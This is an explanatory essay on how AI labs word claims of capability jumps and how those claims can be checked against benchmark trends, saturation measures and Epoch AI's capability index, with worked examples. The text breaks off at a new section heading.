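# How AI labs describe capability jumps, and whether the descriptions match measurement

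## What counts as a capability jump, and who reports one

AI companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind release new models every few months and describe, often in strong terms, how much better each one is. Anthropic announced the language model Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026. In the abstract of the model's *System Card* (2026), Anthropic reported "a striking leap in scores on many evaluation benchmarks" over its previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Later in the card, it called the new model "a larger jump in capabilities than most previous model releases."

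A *capability jump* is a gain in what models can do that is larger than the earlier trend predicts for the time elapsed. A new model that beats the old one doesn't necessarily qualify, because models improve all the time. The phrase in Anthropic's abstract compares two models without giving a trend or a time span, though the company discusses the trend later in the same document.

The research group AI Impacts used almost the same idea to study older technologies in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which measures a break in a trend by how many years early the progress came. Suppose a quantity stood at 600 units five years ago, had been growing by two units a year, and is now 800. The gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so it came 95 years early. Subtracting the five years makes little difference here, but it can determine the result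 for AI models, where ordinary progress between releases may account for most of the gain.

AI Impacts picked 38 trends that looked likely to contain sudden jumps, and in 20 of them it found a jump equal to at least ten years of progress at the earlier rate. It found no jump that large in the ratings of chess programs from 1984 to 2018, or when it compared AlexNet, a famous image-recognition program from 2012, with the previous two years of competition results. Two years is a short baseline, and a ten-year cutoff is far too coarse for a field in which people argue over months. Still, a program can be famous as a breakthrough without producing a large jump in measured performance.

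### Benchmarks, scaffolds, the frontier and saturation

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. SWE-bench, for example, consists of real software bugs, and a model's score is the share it fixes. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards agency NIST, calls automated benchmarks a common measurement instrument but says they cannot meet every objective. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) says that benchmark results alone cannot reliably predict a model's usefulness or risk in the real world. A jump in scores is therefore not enough, without further argument, to establish a jump in capability.

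A model's score also depends on how it is tested. A *scaffold* is the software, tools and prompts around a model that let it act on a task, such as a program through which it can run code, read the result and try again. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) lists other settings that affect scores, such as how long the model may reason and how many attempts count. It is guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, through which nine national governments and the European Union cooperate on testing methods. The guidance does not simply recommend identical settings for every model. A prompt that suits a model badly reveals little about what that model can do. But if a lab tests its new model with a better scaffold than the old one had, part of the gain comes from the scaffold.

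The *frontier* is the best score that any model has reached up to a given date, so it rises in steps. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into one index number per model. It scores OpenAI's o1-mini at 136.6 in September 2024, o1 at 142.7 that December, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at 144.6 at the end of March 2025 and OpenAI's o3 at 147.1 in mid-April. The frontier therefore rose six points in three months, then two points in three and a half months, then more than two points in sixteen days. Yet Epoch AI describes the frontier since September 2024 as a straight line, rising 14 points a year. Uneven steps are normal, and some of the variation may be noise, since the error ranges for the last two models overlap.

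Each lab also has its own frontier, so it can measure a jump against its own models. Anthropic, for example, compared Mythos Preview with Opus 4.6, another of its models. A lab that has fallen behind can improve greatly on its last model and still only match a competitor.

A benchmark is *saturated* when top models score so high that it no longer separates them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated only if the top scores differ by no more than statistical noise and the best score is close to the practical ceiling. When scores bunch together well below the ceiling, the paper calls this stagnation, which a better kind of model could end. It measures the bunching with the index exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores divided by the standard error of that gap. An index near 1 means the gap is small compared with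 the noise.

Suppose the best model gets 95% right on a 400-question test and the fifth-best gets 92%. By default, the index treats the 400 questions as 20 (the square root), to keep test size from dominating the result. The standard error is then about 7.8 percentage points, R is about 0.39 and the index is 0.86, which counts as high saturation. The rating depends heavily on that default. With all 400 questions at full weight, the standard error drops to 1.7 points and the index to 0.05, which counts as low. Using the default, Akhtar and colleagues found high or very high saturation in 29 of 60 language-model benchmarks, and in 43% of the benchmarks less than two years old.

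Once a test is saturated, meaning that models score near its maximum, it can't show a large jump. If the best model already scores 95%, the next one can gain at most five points, however much more capable it is. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview saturates many of the company's most concrete, objectively scored tests. That left the company with the study of trends, which it called "highly noisy and backward-looking," and its own staff's impressions.

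### Four things that people call a jump

The term "capability jump" covers at least four kinds of event. A *level jump* is a one-time rise above the trend line, after which progress continues at the old rate. An *acceleration* is a lasting increase in the rate of progress. A *first success* occurs when a model does something no model had done before. A model crosses a *capability threshold* when it reaches a level at which its developer's safety policy requires a specified action.

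The first two are easy to confuse with each other and with no jump at all. In an invented example, three labs test their models on the same scale, which has no upper limit, and each lab's score rises by one point a month up to month 9.

| Month | Old trend | Lab A | Lab B | Lab C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 | 103 | 103 | 103 | 103 |
| 6 | 106 | 106 | 106 | 106 |
| 9 | 109 | 109 | 109 | 109 |
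| 12 | 112 | 118 | 115 | no release |
| 15 | 115 | 121 | 121 | no release |
| 18 | 118 | 124 | 127 | 118 |
| 21 | 121 | 127 | 133 | 121 |

Lab A makes a level jump in month 12. Its model scores 118 against the trend of 112, which puts it six points, or six months, ahead. Lab A then continues to gain three points a quarter, so it stays six points above the old trend line.

Lab B never has a release that dramatic. From month 9 on, it gains six points a quarter instead of three, and its lead over the old line grows from 3 points to 6, then 9, then 12. This is an acceleration with a slope ratio (the new rate divided by the old) of 2. In month 12 it looks like a modest level jump, and in month 15 Labs A and B have the same score. Only later releases show the difference between them, and how long that takes depends on how much data there is. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) reports simulations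 in which a doubling of the pace became detectable about three months after it began, using scores from many models. A single lab releasing quarterly would have only one new score by then.

Lab C releases nothing for nine months, and then its new model raises its score from 109 to 118. Lab A also went from 109 to 118 in month 12, so both labs could accurately publish the same bar chart. But ordinary progress adds nine points in nine months, so Lab C is on the trend and has made no jump.

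Real trends can combine level jumps, accelerations and stalls. Epoch AI estimates that the best models improved by about 8 points a year on its index before April 2024 and by about 15 a year afterwards. This acceleration roughly coincides with the rise of "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. In some older technologies, a level jump and an acceleration came together. A superconducting material discovered in 1987 raised the record temperature by the equivalent of 140 years of earlier progress, by AI Impacts' count, and around the same time the record's yearly growth rose from 0.41 to 5.7 kelvin. Progress can also stall after a jump. According to AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress in history*, the Egyptian pyramids broke sharply with everything built before them, and then nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years.

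First successes need separate treatment because a jump can't be usefully measured in years of earlier progress when the earlier rate was zero. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* gives the example of a brand of scooter. On the first day of production, the number in the world went from zero to one, which represents infinitely many years of progress at the earlier rate. AI has many firsts, including one that Bengio and colleagues list from 2025, when several AI systems solved International Mathematical Olympiad problems at gold-medal level for the first time. The gain behind a first may be small. On a test of designing and modelling biological sequences, Anthropic found that Mythos Preview was the first model to nearly match leading experts in both skills, but it described the improvement over its earlier models, which had already come close, as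 moderate.

Crossing a threshold is just as independent of the trend. If the threshold in the invented series is 120, Labs A and B cross it in month 15, and Lab C crosses it in month 21 without ever having jumped. A model can also jump without crossing a threshold. Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview's gains were above its earlier trend but that the model did not cross the company's threshold for automated AI research, although it held the latter conclusion "with less confidence than for any prior model."

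### Safety frameworks

Labs set capability thresholds in a *safety framework*, a published policy that ties safeguards and assessments to what their models can do. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy. Bengio and colleagues describe the usual form as a set of if-then commitments, in which a lab takes stated measures if a model reaches a stated level. The leading labs committed to such frameworks in the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and laws in the EU and California increasingly require them. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) criticises the companies for setting thresholds ad hoc and with little justification. The size of a jump matters because a lab's safety analysis always starts from the models it already knows. Most of that analysis still holds after a small jump, but a large one may take a model past a threshold or beyond the range of the tests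 meant to detect the crossing. Anthropic's policy therefore requires a new discussion of risk when the company releases a model "significantly more capable" than those it last assessed. The pace of progress can also matter in its own right, since Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research concerns AI that compresses two years of progress into one.

### Who reports a jump, and when

The *launch post* is the announcement a lab publishes on its own website on the day of release, and it is what most people read. The Mythos Preview post introduced Project Glasswing, a programme that let organisations maintaining important software use the model for defensive security work only.

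A *system card* (some labs say "model card") is a lab's technical and safety report on one model. Anthropic publishes one with each major release, but this was the first it published without making the model generally available. It is about 245 pages long. Anthropic corrected it the next day, removing, among other things, a quotation credited to the wrong model, so it helps to check which version a quoted passage comes from. Outside groups, some of them government bodies, also tested the model. Anthropic included their results in its own risk assessment, so some of the outside evidence first reaches the public in Anthropic's words.

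According to the card, Anthropic's staff had been using an early version since February 24, six weeks before the announcement, so "release" could mean either date. If the trend is one point a month, as in the invented series, the choice of date changes the expected score by a point and a half.

Labs also write *risk reports*, but on their own schedule. Anthropic uses them to describe the overall risk from all its models, along with the safeguards around them, and does not write a new one for every release. The system card for a new model explains what that model changes. Anthropic has also used the label for a report on a single model, the "Sabotage Risk Report" it issued for Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

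Outside bodies publish independent evaluations, mostly after the lab's own report. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, published its evaluation of Mythos Preview's hacking abilities on April 13, six days after the system card, according to the reference list of *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026). Reviews of a lab's reasoning take longer than tests of its model. The nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research) saw an unredacted copy of the sabotage report and published its review on March 12, a month after the report's date (METR, 2026). Its review of the AI research section of Anthropic's February risk report did not appear until May 8, after Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview. In that review, METR (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, and that a staff survey Anthropic had cited was little evidence about the level of risk,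 partly because of its sample size.

Outside evaluators' independence is also limited. METR has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon on trial risk assessments, and the companies have given it access to models and free use of them. That access sometimes lets an evaluator report before a model is released. According to a summary by the website Globaia, METR published an assessment on November 5 of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic in October 2026, and it covered models that Anthropic had not yet released. Outsiders cannot rerun tests on unreleased models, and METR acknowledged, according to the same summary, that the public has to rely on its judgment much more than would be ideal.

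## Turning a launch statement into a claim that can be checked

The sentences of a launch post rarely contain everything a reader needs to decide whether the new model is a capability jump. To find out what is missing, the reader can write down five things about any phrase:

1. The comparator: the lab's last model, its last model of the same size, or the best model from any lab.
2. The domain, such as coding, medical advice or hacking.
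3. The measure, meaning the benchmark or rate and its unit.
4. The time between the comparator's release and the new model's.
5. The test conditions, including the scaffold, how long each model could reason and how many attempts counted.

The last step is to write down a result that would show the phrase is false. If there is no such result, nobody can test the phrase, and the reader should look further down the page, where there is often a testable sentence.

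Comparators shift easily. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay from 2026 about how much AI speeds up the company's own work, Anthropic first puts its engineers' output of code at eight times the level of 2021 to 2025. Further down, the baseline for the eightfold figure is 2024. Output per engineer was flat through 2024 and began to climb in 2025, so a baseline that includes 2025 should give a smaller multiple. (Anthropic adds that the figure almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code and ignores their quality.)

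Differences in model size or reasoning effort can also be mistaken for progress. OpenAI's launch post *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) reports that, 67.8% of the time, outside experts preferred the answers of GPT-5 pro, which reasons for longer, to those of the ordinary reasoning version released alongside it. A lab that compared its new "pro" model with its old standard one would count that difference as progress between generations.

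Labs tend to put test conditions in footnotes. OpenAI's launch page of September 3, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports the highest score each model reached at any effort setting. On ARC-AGI-3, a test of solving puzzles in unfamiliar environments, OpenAI ran Astra in its own scaffold with two settings changed, "to better match real-world performance." The size of a reported jump also depends on the choice of tasks. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, Astra scored 100% and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 78.5%. Some of those flaws might have been in the models' training data, so OpenAI built a second version from flaws of the previous three months. On that version, Astra scored 39.0% and Sol 5.5%. Astra's score was about 1.3 times Sol's on the first version and about seven times Sol's on the second.

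### A vague sentence and a precise one

OpenAI's GPT-5 post of August 7, 2025 contains examples of both kinds. Near the top, OpenAI calls the model "a significant leap in intelligence over all our previous models." Much further down, it reports that when GPT-5 is reasoning, its responses are "~80% less likely to contain a factual error than OpenAI o3."

| | "A significant leap in intelligence" | "~80% less likely to contain a factual error" |
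|---|---|---|
| Comparator | All earlier OpenAI models | OpenAI o3 |
| Domain | "Intelligence", with coding, mathematics, writing, health and vision among the examples | Factual accuracy on everyday ChatGPT prompts |
| Measure | None | Share of responses with a factual error |
| Time elapsed | Not stated; just under four months since o3 | Not stated; just under four months |
| Test conditions | None | Web search on; anonymized prompts that resemble real traffic |
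| What would show it false | Nothing definite | A clearly smaller reduction on such prompts |

Unlike many such sentences, the vague one has a comparator, but it lacks a measure, and "significant" sets no minimum. A reader could supply both using one of the many scores in the post, such as 74.9% on a fixed set of 477 SWE-bench tasks. The testable version could be that GPT-5 beats o3 on those tasks by more than the trend across OpenAI's earlier models would predict for four months of progress. But if that claim fails, OpenAI can fairly answer that it never made it, and that the leap was in health or writing.

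The precise sentence still omits the rates before and after the change. An 80% reduction could mean a fall from 20% of responses to 4%, or from 5% to 1%, and those are very different products. Elsewhere in the post, OpenAI reports that the rate of deceptive responses in realistic conversations fell from 4.8% with o3 to 2.1% with GPT-5. From those figures, readers can calculate both the relative reduction (56%) and the absolute reduction (2.7 percentage points).

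Outsiders also can't rerun the 80% test, because only OpenAI has the prompts. They can come closer to checking a related claim, that GPT-5 made about six times fewer factual errors than o3 on two public benchmarks, LongFact and FActScore. OpenAI calls that drop "a clear leap forward," so the phrase refers to a specific figure.

The 80% and sixfold drops can be precise, checkable and true without establishing a capability jump, because both compare two models and omit the earlier trend. If OpenAI's error rates had already been falling by 80% every four months, GPT-5 only continued that trend.

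### What the common phrases commit a lab to

Superlatives are the most common launch claims and commit a lab to the least. In August 2025 OpenAI called GPT-5 "our smartest, fastest, most useful model yet." That December it launched GPT-5.2, which it called "the most capable model series yet for professional knowledge work" (quoted in American Bazaar). OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra nine months later, and Android Authority's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) described it as the most capable model OpenAI had deployed.

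All of this may well be true. A lab has little reason to replace its flagship with something worse, so "our most capable model" fits almost any flagship on the day it comes out. The claim could in principle be refuted if the old model beat the new one on every test, but a lab that knew of such a result would probably not launch the new model. The lab in the previous section's invented series that went from 109 to 118 in a quarter could use the phrase, but so could a lab that went from 109 to 109.1, so readers can't tell from the phrase whether capability jumped.

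Superlatives about the whole field are riskier for the lab because rivals' scores can count against them. *Introducing GPT-6-Astra*, a post on OpenAI's forum, presents the model as "the most intelligent and aligned model in the world". On OpenAI's own launch page, Astra scores 61.2 on a general index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scores 65.7. OpenAI could reply that it had other measures in mind, and Astra does lead on many of those in the same tables. That defence is available because "intelligent" doesn't specify a measure, and it wouldn't be if OpenAI had claimed the highest score on this index.

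Words such as "leap," "breakthrough," "jump" and "step change" imply a break in a trend. Taken literally, they make sense only against an earlier rate of progress, which launch posts seldom mention. On the day GPT-5 came out, OpenAI also published a post for business customers, *GPT‑5 and the new era of work* (2025), which used "breakthroughs" for the company's earlier models and "leaps" for the new one. If every release is described this way, the words don't show that any one of them departed from the trend.

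It also matters who is speaking, because an executive's opinion at a briefing doesn't bind the company. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called Astra a "generational leap" and said he personally believed the company had reached artificial general intelligence, or AGI (roughly, AI as broadly able as people). Android Authority noted that OpenAI was not officially calling Astra AGI.

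Of these posts, OpenAI's makes the firmest claim of a jump, describing Astra as "a significant jump in cyber capabilities." The same sentence places Astra at the "Critical" threshold of OpenAI's safety framework, which obliges the company to act. The post then gives scores on SRE-Bench, where a model must work out what a program does without seeing its source code. Astra solved 88.0% of tasks in one attempt, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9%. But the page doesn't include a longer series of scores, so readers can't tell whether the gain was larger than the trend would predict.

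Anthropic's essay goes further, claiming that "the rate at which AI models improve is accelerating" because the length of task that models can complete, measured by how long the task takes people, now doubles about every four months instead of every seven. This claim could turn out false if new models fell back to the seven-month rate. But Anthropic's next examples illustrate acceleration poorly. Claude Opus 3 managed tasks of about four minutes in March 2024, Claude Sonnet 3.7 about an hour and a half a year later, and Claude Opus 4.6 twelve hours a year after that. Task length therefore grew about 22-fold in the first year and 8-fold in the second. Both years beat a seven-month doubling, which gives only 3.3-fold growth a year, but growth slowed in the second. If these three models are typical, any change of pace came before March 2024 or early in that first year. Three points are too few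 to settle the question, so the case for acceleration has to rest on the full data behind the doubling times.

Comparisons with people sound concrete but vary widely in how much they specify. In a passage about tone in its GPT-5 post, OpenAI likens talking to the model to talking to a friend with "PhD-level intelligence." It specifies no subject, task or group of PhD holders, so the claim can't be checked. Earlier in the post, OpenAI makes a better comparison, reporting that GPT-5 was "comparable to or better than experts in roughly half the cases" on an internal benchmark of knowledge work covering more than 40 occupations. This claim includes a domain, a standard of comparison and a rate, so someone with the tasks could refute it.

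Anthropic uses a stronger word, "superhuman", and backs it with nearly everything the procedure requires. It gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times by April 2026. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to reach a speed-up of 4 times. Anthropic limits the claim to improving steps within a clearly defined experiment.

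The yardstick is still incomplete, because it gives only the time a person needs to reach 4 times, and a person with a month might get well beyond that. A group of skilled people matching 52 times in a comparable test would show the word false, but the essay reports no such attempt. Passing human level is also little evidence of a jump. By this yardstick, Claude passed a human's working day somewhere between 3 and 4, and a model that improved very slowly would have passed it too.

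Statements that play down a model can be as hard to check as ones that promote it, and they need to be made specific in the same way. In its February 2025 system card for GPT-4.5, OpenAI called the model "not a frontier model." A record score on a major benchmark would count against that description if "frontier" means the best score any model has reached, but would be irrelevant if OpenAI meant that the model could do nothing of a new kind.

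### Reasons to overstate and reasons to understate

AI labs have financial reasons to describe their models in strong language. Customers choose between rival models that change every few months, and OpenAI's business post on GPT-5 follows its praise of the model immediately with a list of corporate users, including Morgan Stanley and Lowe's. Investors and staff also have money at stake. When GPT-5 launched, Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI, then valued at $300 billion, was in talks to let current and former employees sell shares at a $500 billion valuation. Some of the people who build and describe a model may therefore gain directly if it impresses the public.

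Competitors add to the pressure. Before GPT-5.2 came out, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman declared a "code red" inside the company and promised a model that would beat Google's Gemini 3 on OpenAI's internal measures, according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI launches new ChatGPT model focused on providing ‘professional’ assistance*. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, said that the extra resources had helped but were not why the model came out that week.

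Labs also have an incentive to understate capability, which gets less attention. Under a safety framework, a finding of high capability costs money and delays release. Axios reported that OpenAI slowed Astra's release for safety testing after finding that the model might reach the critical threshold. The launched version refuses advanced security work, such as writing a demonstration attack for a known flaw, and OpenAI warned that its extra checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work. If a lab in that position had found a smaller gain in hacking ability, it could have released its model sooner and with fewer refusals.

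Commercial negotiations can have a similar effect. When VentureBeat asked OpenAI whether GPT-5 was AGI and whether it would change the company's negotiations with Microsoft, a spokesperson called the model "a significant step toward AGI" and then described AGI as "a weakly defined term." Both parts of that answer suit OpenAI. Public alarm is another reason for restraint, especially when a company is writing about AI that builds its own successors. Near the start of its essay on that subject, Anthropic assures readers that "We are not there yet."

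A lab can describe the same release as a large advance or a small one, depending on the measure. In June 2024 Anthropic reported that Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 64% of the problems on an internal coding test, against 38% for Claude 3 Opus, released three months earlier. It also said that the new model fell short of the fourfold rise in "effective compute" (training compute adjusted for better methods) at which its policy required the full set of safety evaluations. The two statements are compatible because the first is about coding performance, which interests customers, and the second is about effective compute, which determined whether the full evaluations were required. To check a lab's claim, a reader therefore needs to know which measure it uses.

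A lab's incentives should somewhat affect how much a reader trusts its statements. A statement that works against the lab's interests deserves more trust than one that only helps it sell, and on that basis OpenAI's "significant jump in cyber capabilities" is more credible than its "generational leap." But claims of danger can also be good advertising. Bareis (2026), in *Ask Me Anything*, counts talk of apocalypse among the components of the excitement around chatbots.

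Labs sometimes apply the safeguards required at a capability threshold without having measured that a model crossed it. OpenAI treated the reasoning version of GPT-5 as "High" in biological and chemical capability as a precaution, but said it lacked definitive evidence that the model could help a novice do severe harm. An announcement like that is weak evidence of a large capability gain.

### Research on promotional language

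Nobody appears to have published a systematic study that compares the wording of labs' launch posts with how much their models improved. The nearest work is Bareis's study of how chatbots "got hyped", which examines the websites of six chatbots (from OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Meta, IBM and Mistral), statements by prominent technology figures and *New York Times* articles from November 2022 to August 2024. It interprets themes and doesn't compare phrases with scores. Borrowing from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, Bareis argues that people who hype a technology are often not lying, because they don't care whether what they say is true. That is a harsh description of whole companies, but it fits a launch statement that no result could refute.

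*Unveiling Hype Patterns in AI Advertising* (Zhu, Yao and Lupetti, 2026) analysed 53 company promotional videos for generative AI products, mostly aimed at designers and other creative workers. It identifies six patterns of hype with 15 sub-categories. In one of these, "black boxing," a video shows an input and an impressive output but leaves out the prompts and the steps between. A launch post may similarly give a score without its test conditions. The sample contains adverts for tools rather than announcements of frontier models, so it can't show how common such omissions are in those announcements.

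Researchers have counted sensational words far more often in research papers than in launch statements. *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act* (Rangarajan and Krishnan, 2026) measured them in the abstracts of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The rate rose from 1.10 per 100 words in 2015 to 1.69 in 2024, or from about two to more than three in a 200-word abstract. The rate changed more slowly in abstracts from other fields on the same preprint server.

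Word counts are a flawed measure of hype because strong results justify strong words. They also ignore context. *Hype or not?* (2025), a study of biomedical writing, gives the example of "meticulous," which may be exaggeration in one sentence and plain description in another.

Qiu, Chen and Li (2025) avoid much of this problem in *Counterfactual LLM-based Framework for Measuring Rhetorical Style*. They took 8,485 papers submitted to another large conference, ICLR, between 2017 and 2025, and extracted the methods and results from each. A language model then used this material to write 30 new abstracts per paper, each in the voice of a different persona, from a "Sleep-Deprived PhD Student" to well-known researchers. A second model compared the real abstract with each generated one and picked whichever made the stronger claims. Since both abstracts describe the same results, a difference in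 the strength of their claims should come from the wording.

The researchers turned these verdicts into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, in which abstract A beats abstract B with probability π_A / (π_A + π_B), where π is an abstract's rhetorical strength. The score is the logarithm of π, so an abstract one unit above another should win about 73% of comparisons between them. When people judged a sample of the pairs, their majority verdict matched the model's 88.4% of the time.

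The boldness of an abstract's wording had almost no correlation with peer reviewers' ratings (−0.015). With those ratings, subfield and year held constant, one extra unit of boldness was associated with about 24 more citations and three more mentions in news outlets and blogs. One extra point from reviewers was associated with about 89 more citations. Reviewers' ratings are an imperfect measure of quality, so differences between the papers themselves may explain some of the association with boldness. Qiu and colleagues suggest that reviewers read the whole paper while wider audiences mostly read the abstract. If that is right, the readers of launch posts are more like those wider audiences than like reviewers.

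The same study found that boldness fell slightly from 2018 to 2022 and then rose sharply after 2023. The researchers link the rise to AI writing tools. They estimate that language models wrote 20.9% of the text in the boldest tenth of recent abstracts, compared with 9.0% in the most cautious tenth. Two-thirds of their AI personas wrote more boldly than the human authors had. Stronger language over time therefore doesn't necessarily mean that authors have become more eager to impress.

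A study of launches could use this design, with the benchmark results as the fixed content and the launch post as the wording. It would show whether a lab's language is bold relative to the results it reports. The study would still need to compare those results with the earlier trend to determine whether they amount to a jump.

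## Choosing a scale on which a jump can be seen

A score on one benchmark is a poor measure of how much models have improved, because the same improvement can look large on one test and small on another. On OTIS Mock AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 7% and GPT-5 scored 87%, according to Epoch AI's data. On FrontierMath, whose problems are much harder, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1% and GPT-5 scored 25%.

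GPT-5's lead is bigger on OTIS Mock AIME in percentage points (80 against 24), but bigger on FrontierMath as a ratio (25 times against about 12). GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, was already close to saturation in March 2023, when GPT-4 scored 92%.

Comparing gains requires an interval scale, on which each unit means the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius means the same amount of warming. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that benchmark percentages can't be trusted to work this way. The last fraction of a percent may be all that matters for an autopilot, while a success rate barely above zero may already be transformative for a system that makes scientific discoveries.

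### Placing models and benchmarks on one line

Exam boards have a similar problem when pupils sit different papers. Their usual solution, item response theory, estimates the ability of the pupils and the difficulty of the questions together. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* applies the idea to AI, treating each whole benchmark as if it were a single question. Its model is the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the single score per model that earlier sections used:

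expected score = σ(a(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty, measured in the same units. When they are equal, the expected score is 50%. The steepness, a, determines how quickly the score climbs as C passes D. It is higher when the benchmark's questions are more similar in difficulty.

Suppose a is 0.2 and a new model raises C from 150 to 155. The gain in score depends on where the benchmark lies:

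| Benchmark difficulty (D) | Score at C = 150 | Score at C = 155 |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| 145 | 73% | 88% |
| 180 | 0.2% | 0.7% |

In all three rows the odds of a right answer rise by the same factor, about 2.7. But on a 400-question test of difficulty 120, the model would get roughly one answer wrong before the increase and none or one after, a difference too small to distinguish from luck. In general, one extra point of capability adds about a × p × (1 − p) to the score, where p is the current score as a fraction. With a at 0.2, that is 5 percentage points when the model scores 50%, and 0.05 percentage points when it scores 99.75%.

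Benchmark designers therefore face a trade-off, which *A benchmark is a sensor* describes for a test of 1,000 questions. If the questions are all about equally hard, the test is very sensitive, but only to models near that level. If their difficulty varies widely, the test covers more models but has few questions at any one level, so the results are noisier.

Epoch AI estimates C, D and a from the scores. If the capabilities of two models are known, a test's D and a can be calculated by hand. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so their scores of 7% and 87% on OTIS Mock AIME imply a steepness (a) of about 0.22 and a difficulty (D) of about 142. The FrontierMath scores imply about 0.17 and 156, but these estimates are very rough because the 1% score is rounded. The two tests are about equally steep. The gain in points is bigger on OTIS Mock AIME because its difficulty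 lies between the two models' capabilities, while FrontierMath's difficulty is above both.

The full calculation in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* uses 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. It searches for the values of C, D and a that bring the predicted scores as close as possible to the real ones. Few models have been tested on every benchmark, but the method can compare two models that have no benchmark in common if each shares one with a third model. The method doesn't use release dates, so it doesn't assume the steady upward line that appears when Epoch AI plots the results against time.

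The scores alone don't determine the numbers on the scale. Adding ten to every C and every D leaves all the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling every C and D while halving every a. The researchers therefore had to choose a zero and a unit. Different choices are why GPT-5 is at about 2.65 on the paper's scale but 150 on the public index. Only differences between values on a scale are meaningful, so a model at 150 is not "15% more capable" than one at 130.

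### What a gain on the index means

Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, so in theory a gain from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. If that is right, a reader can measure a jump by subtracting the previous best score from the new one. At the recent rate of about 14 points a year, a five-point jump equals a little over four months of progress.

Lewis rejects the premise, arguing that the equal steps come from the formula σ, which statisticians use largely by convention, and from the assumption that every benchmark's curve has the same S shape, only shifted or stretched. Other curves would fit the scores about as well but space the models differently. Without the shared shape, the data would establish only the order of the models. The objection is sound in principle, but Lewis accepts that a different curve would mostly change fine details and leave the overall picture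 much the same. Those details include the gap between two neighbouring releases, which is usually what a claim about one launch describes.

Lewis is more worried that the tests are changing along with the models. Benchmark designers write tests that separate the models available at the time. By his count, benchmarks published since the start of 2024 are about 1.5 times as steep as older ones, and many of them test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which reasoning models are good at. Some of the index's 2024 speed-up might therefore come from the tests, though he calls his evidence far from conclusive.

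Scores at the top of the index are also the least certain. Nearly every model does badly on a new benchmark, so its difficulty is hard to estimate, and the paper's researchers think their method tends to overestimate it. Later results change the estimates for models that nobody has retested. Epoch AI has published scores of both 147 and about 144 for OpenAI's o3, presumably for this reason, and that difference equals more than two months of progress. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a newer version of the method that has better-justified error ranges and allows direct comparisons between models.

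A single number also hides specialisation. On SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 does better than its overall capability predicts and Gemini 2.0 Flash does worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, several Claude models do worse than predicted, while Gemini models do better. If a lab's new model improves greatly at hacking and hardly at all elsewhere, the index will rise only modestly, but the lab could still be right to call the hacking result a leap.

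Faults in the underlying data also affect the index. Many of the scores come from outside sources that tested different models with different scaffolds, and some come from the labs, which can choose what to publish. Epoch AI runs its own tests and collects independent leaderboards to limit the effect of the labs' choices. It scores only models with at least four benchmark results.

### Anthropic's version of the index

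In the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic uses the same statistical method to track its own models. The day after publishing the card, it revised the names in that section so readers wouldn't confuse its internal version, the AECI, with the public leaderboard. The AECI covers about 300 models, and most of its benchmarks are internal to Anthropic. Only a sparse set of shared results links those benchmarks to public scores.

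Comparisons with other labs depend on models that have taken both Anthropic's internal tests and the public ones. Without any such models, Anthropic could add ten points to every model and benchmark in one group and fit the data equally well. A few shared results prevent this, but they fix the distance between the groups only loosely. Comparisons among Anthropic's own models avoid this problem because those models take the same internal tests. The AECI is therefore better for showing whether a Claude model is above Anthropic's trend than whether it is ahead of a rival. Outsiders can't recalculate the AECI because they don't have the internal tests.

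The AECI also has few benchmarks hard enough to measure the best model precisely. Suppose that model gets 399 of 400 questions right on the test of difficulty 120 in the example above. That result alone would put its capability at about 150. One more wrong answer would lower the estimate to 146.5, a drop equal to three months of progress at the public index's rate. If the model got every question right, the test would put no upper limit on the estimate. On the test of difficulty 145, where the model gets about 292 questions right, one more or one fewer right answer changes the estimate by only 0.06 points. A few hard tests can therefore largely determine how big a jump appears, however many easy ones the lab adds.

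### Measuring capability in human working time

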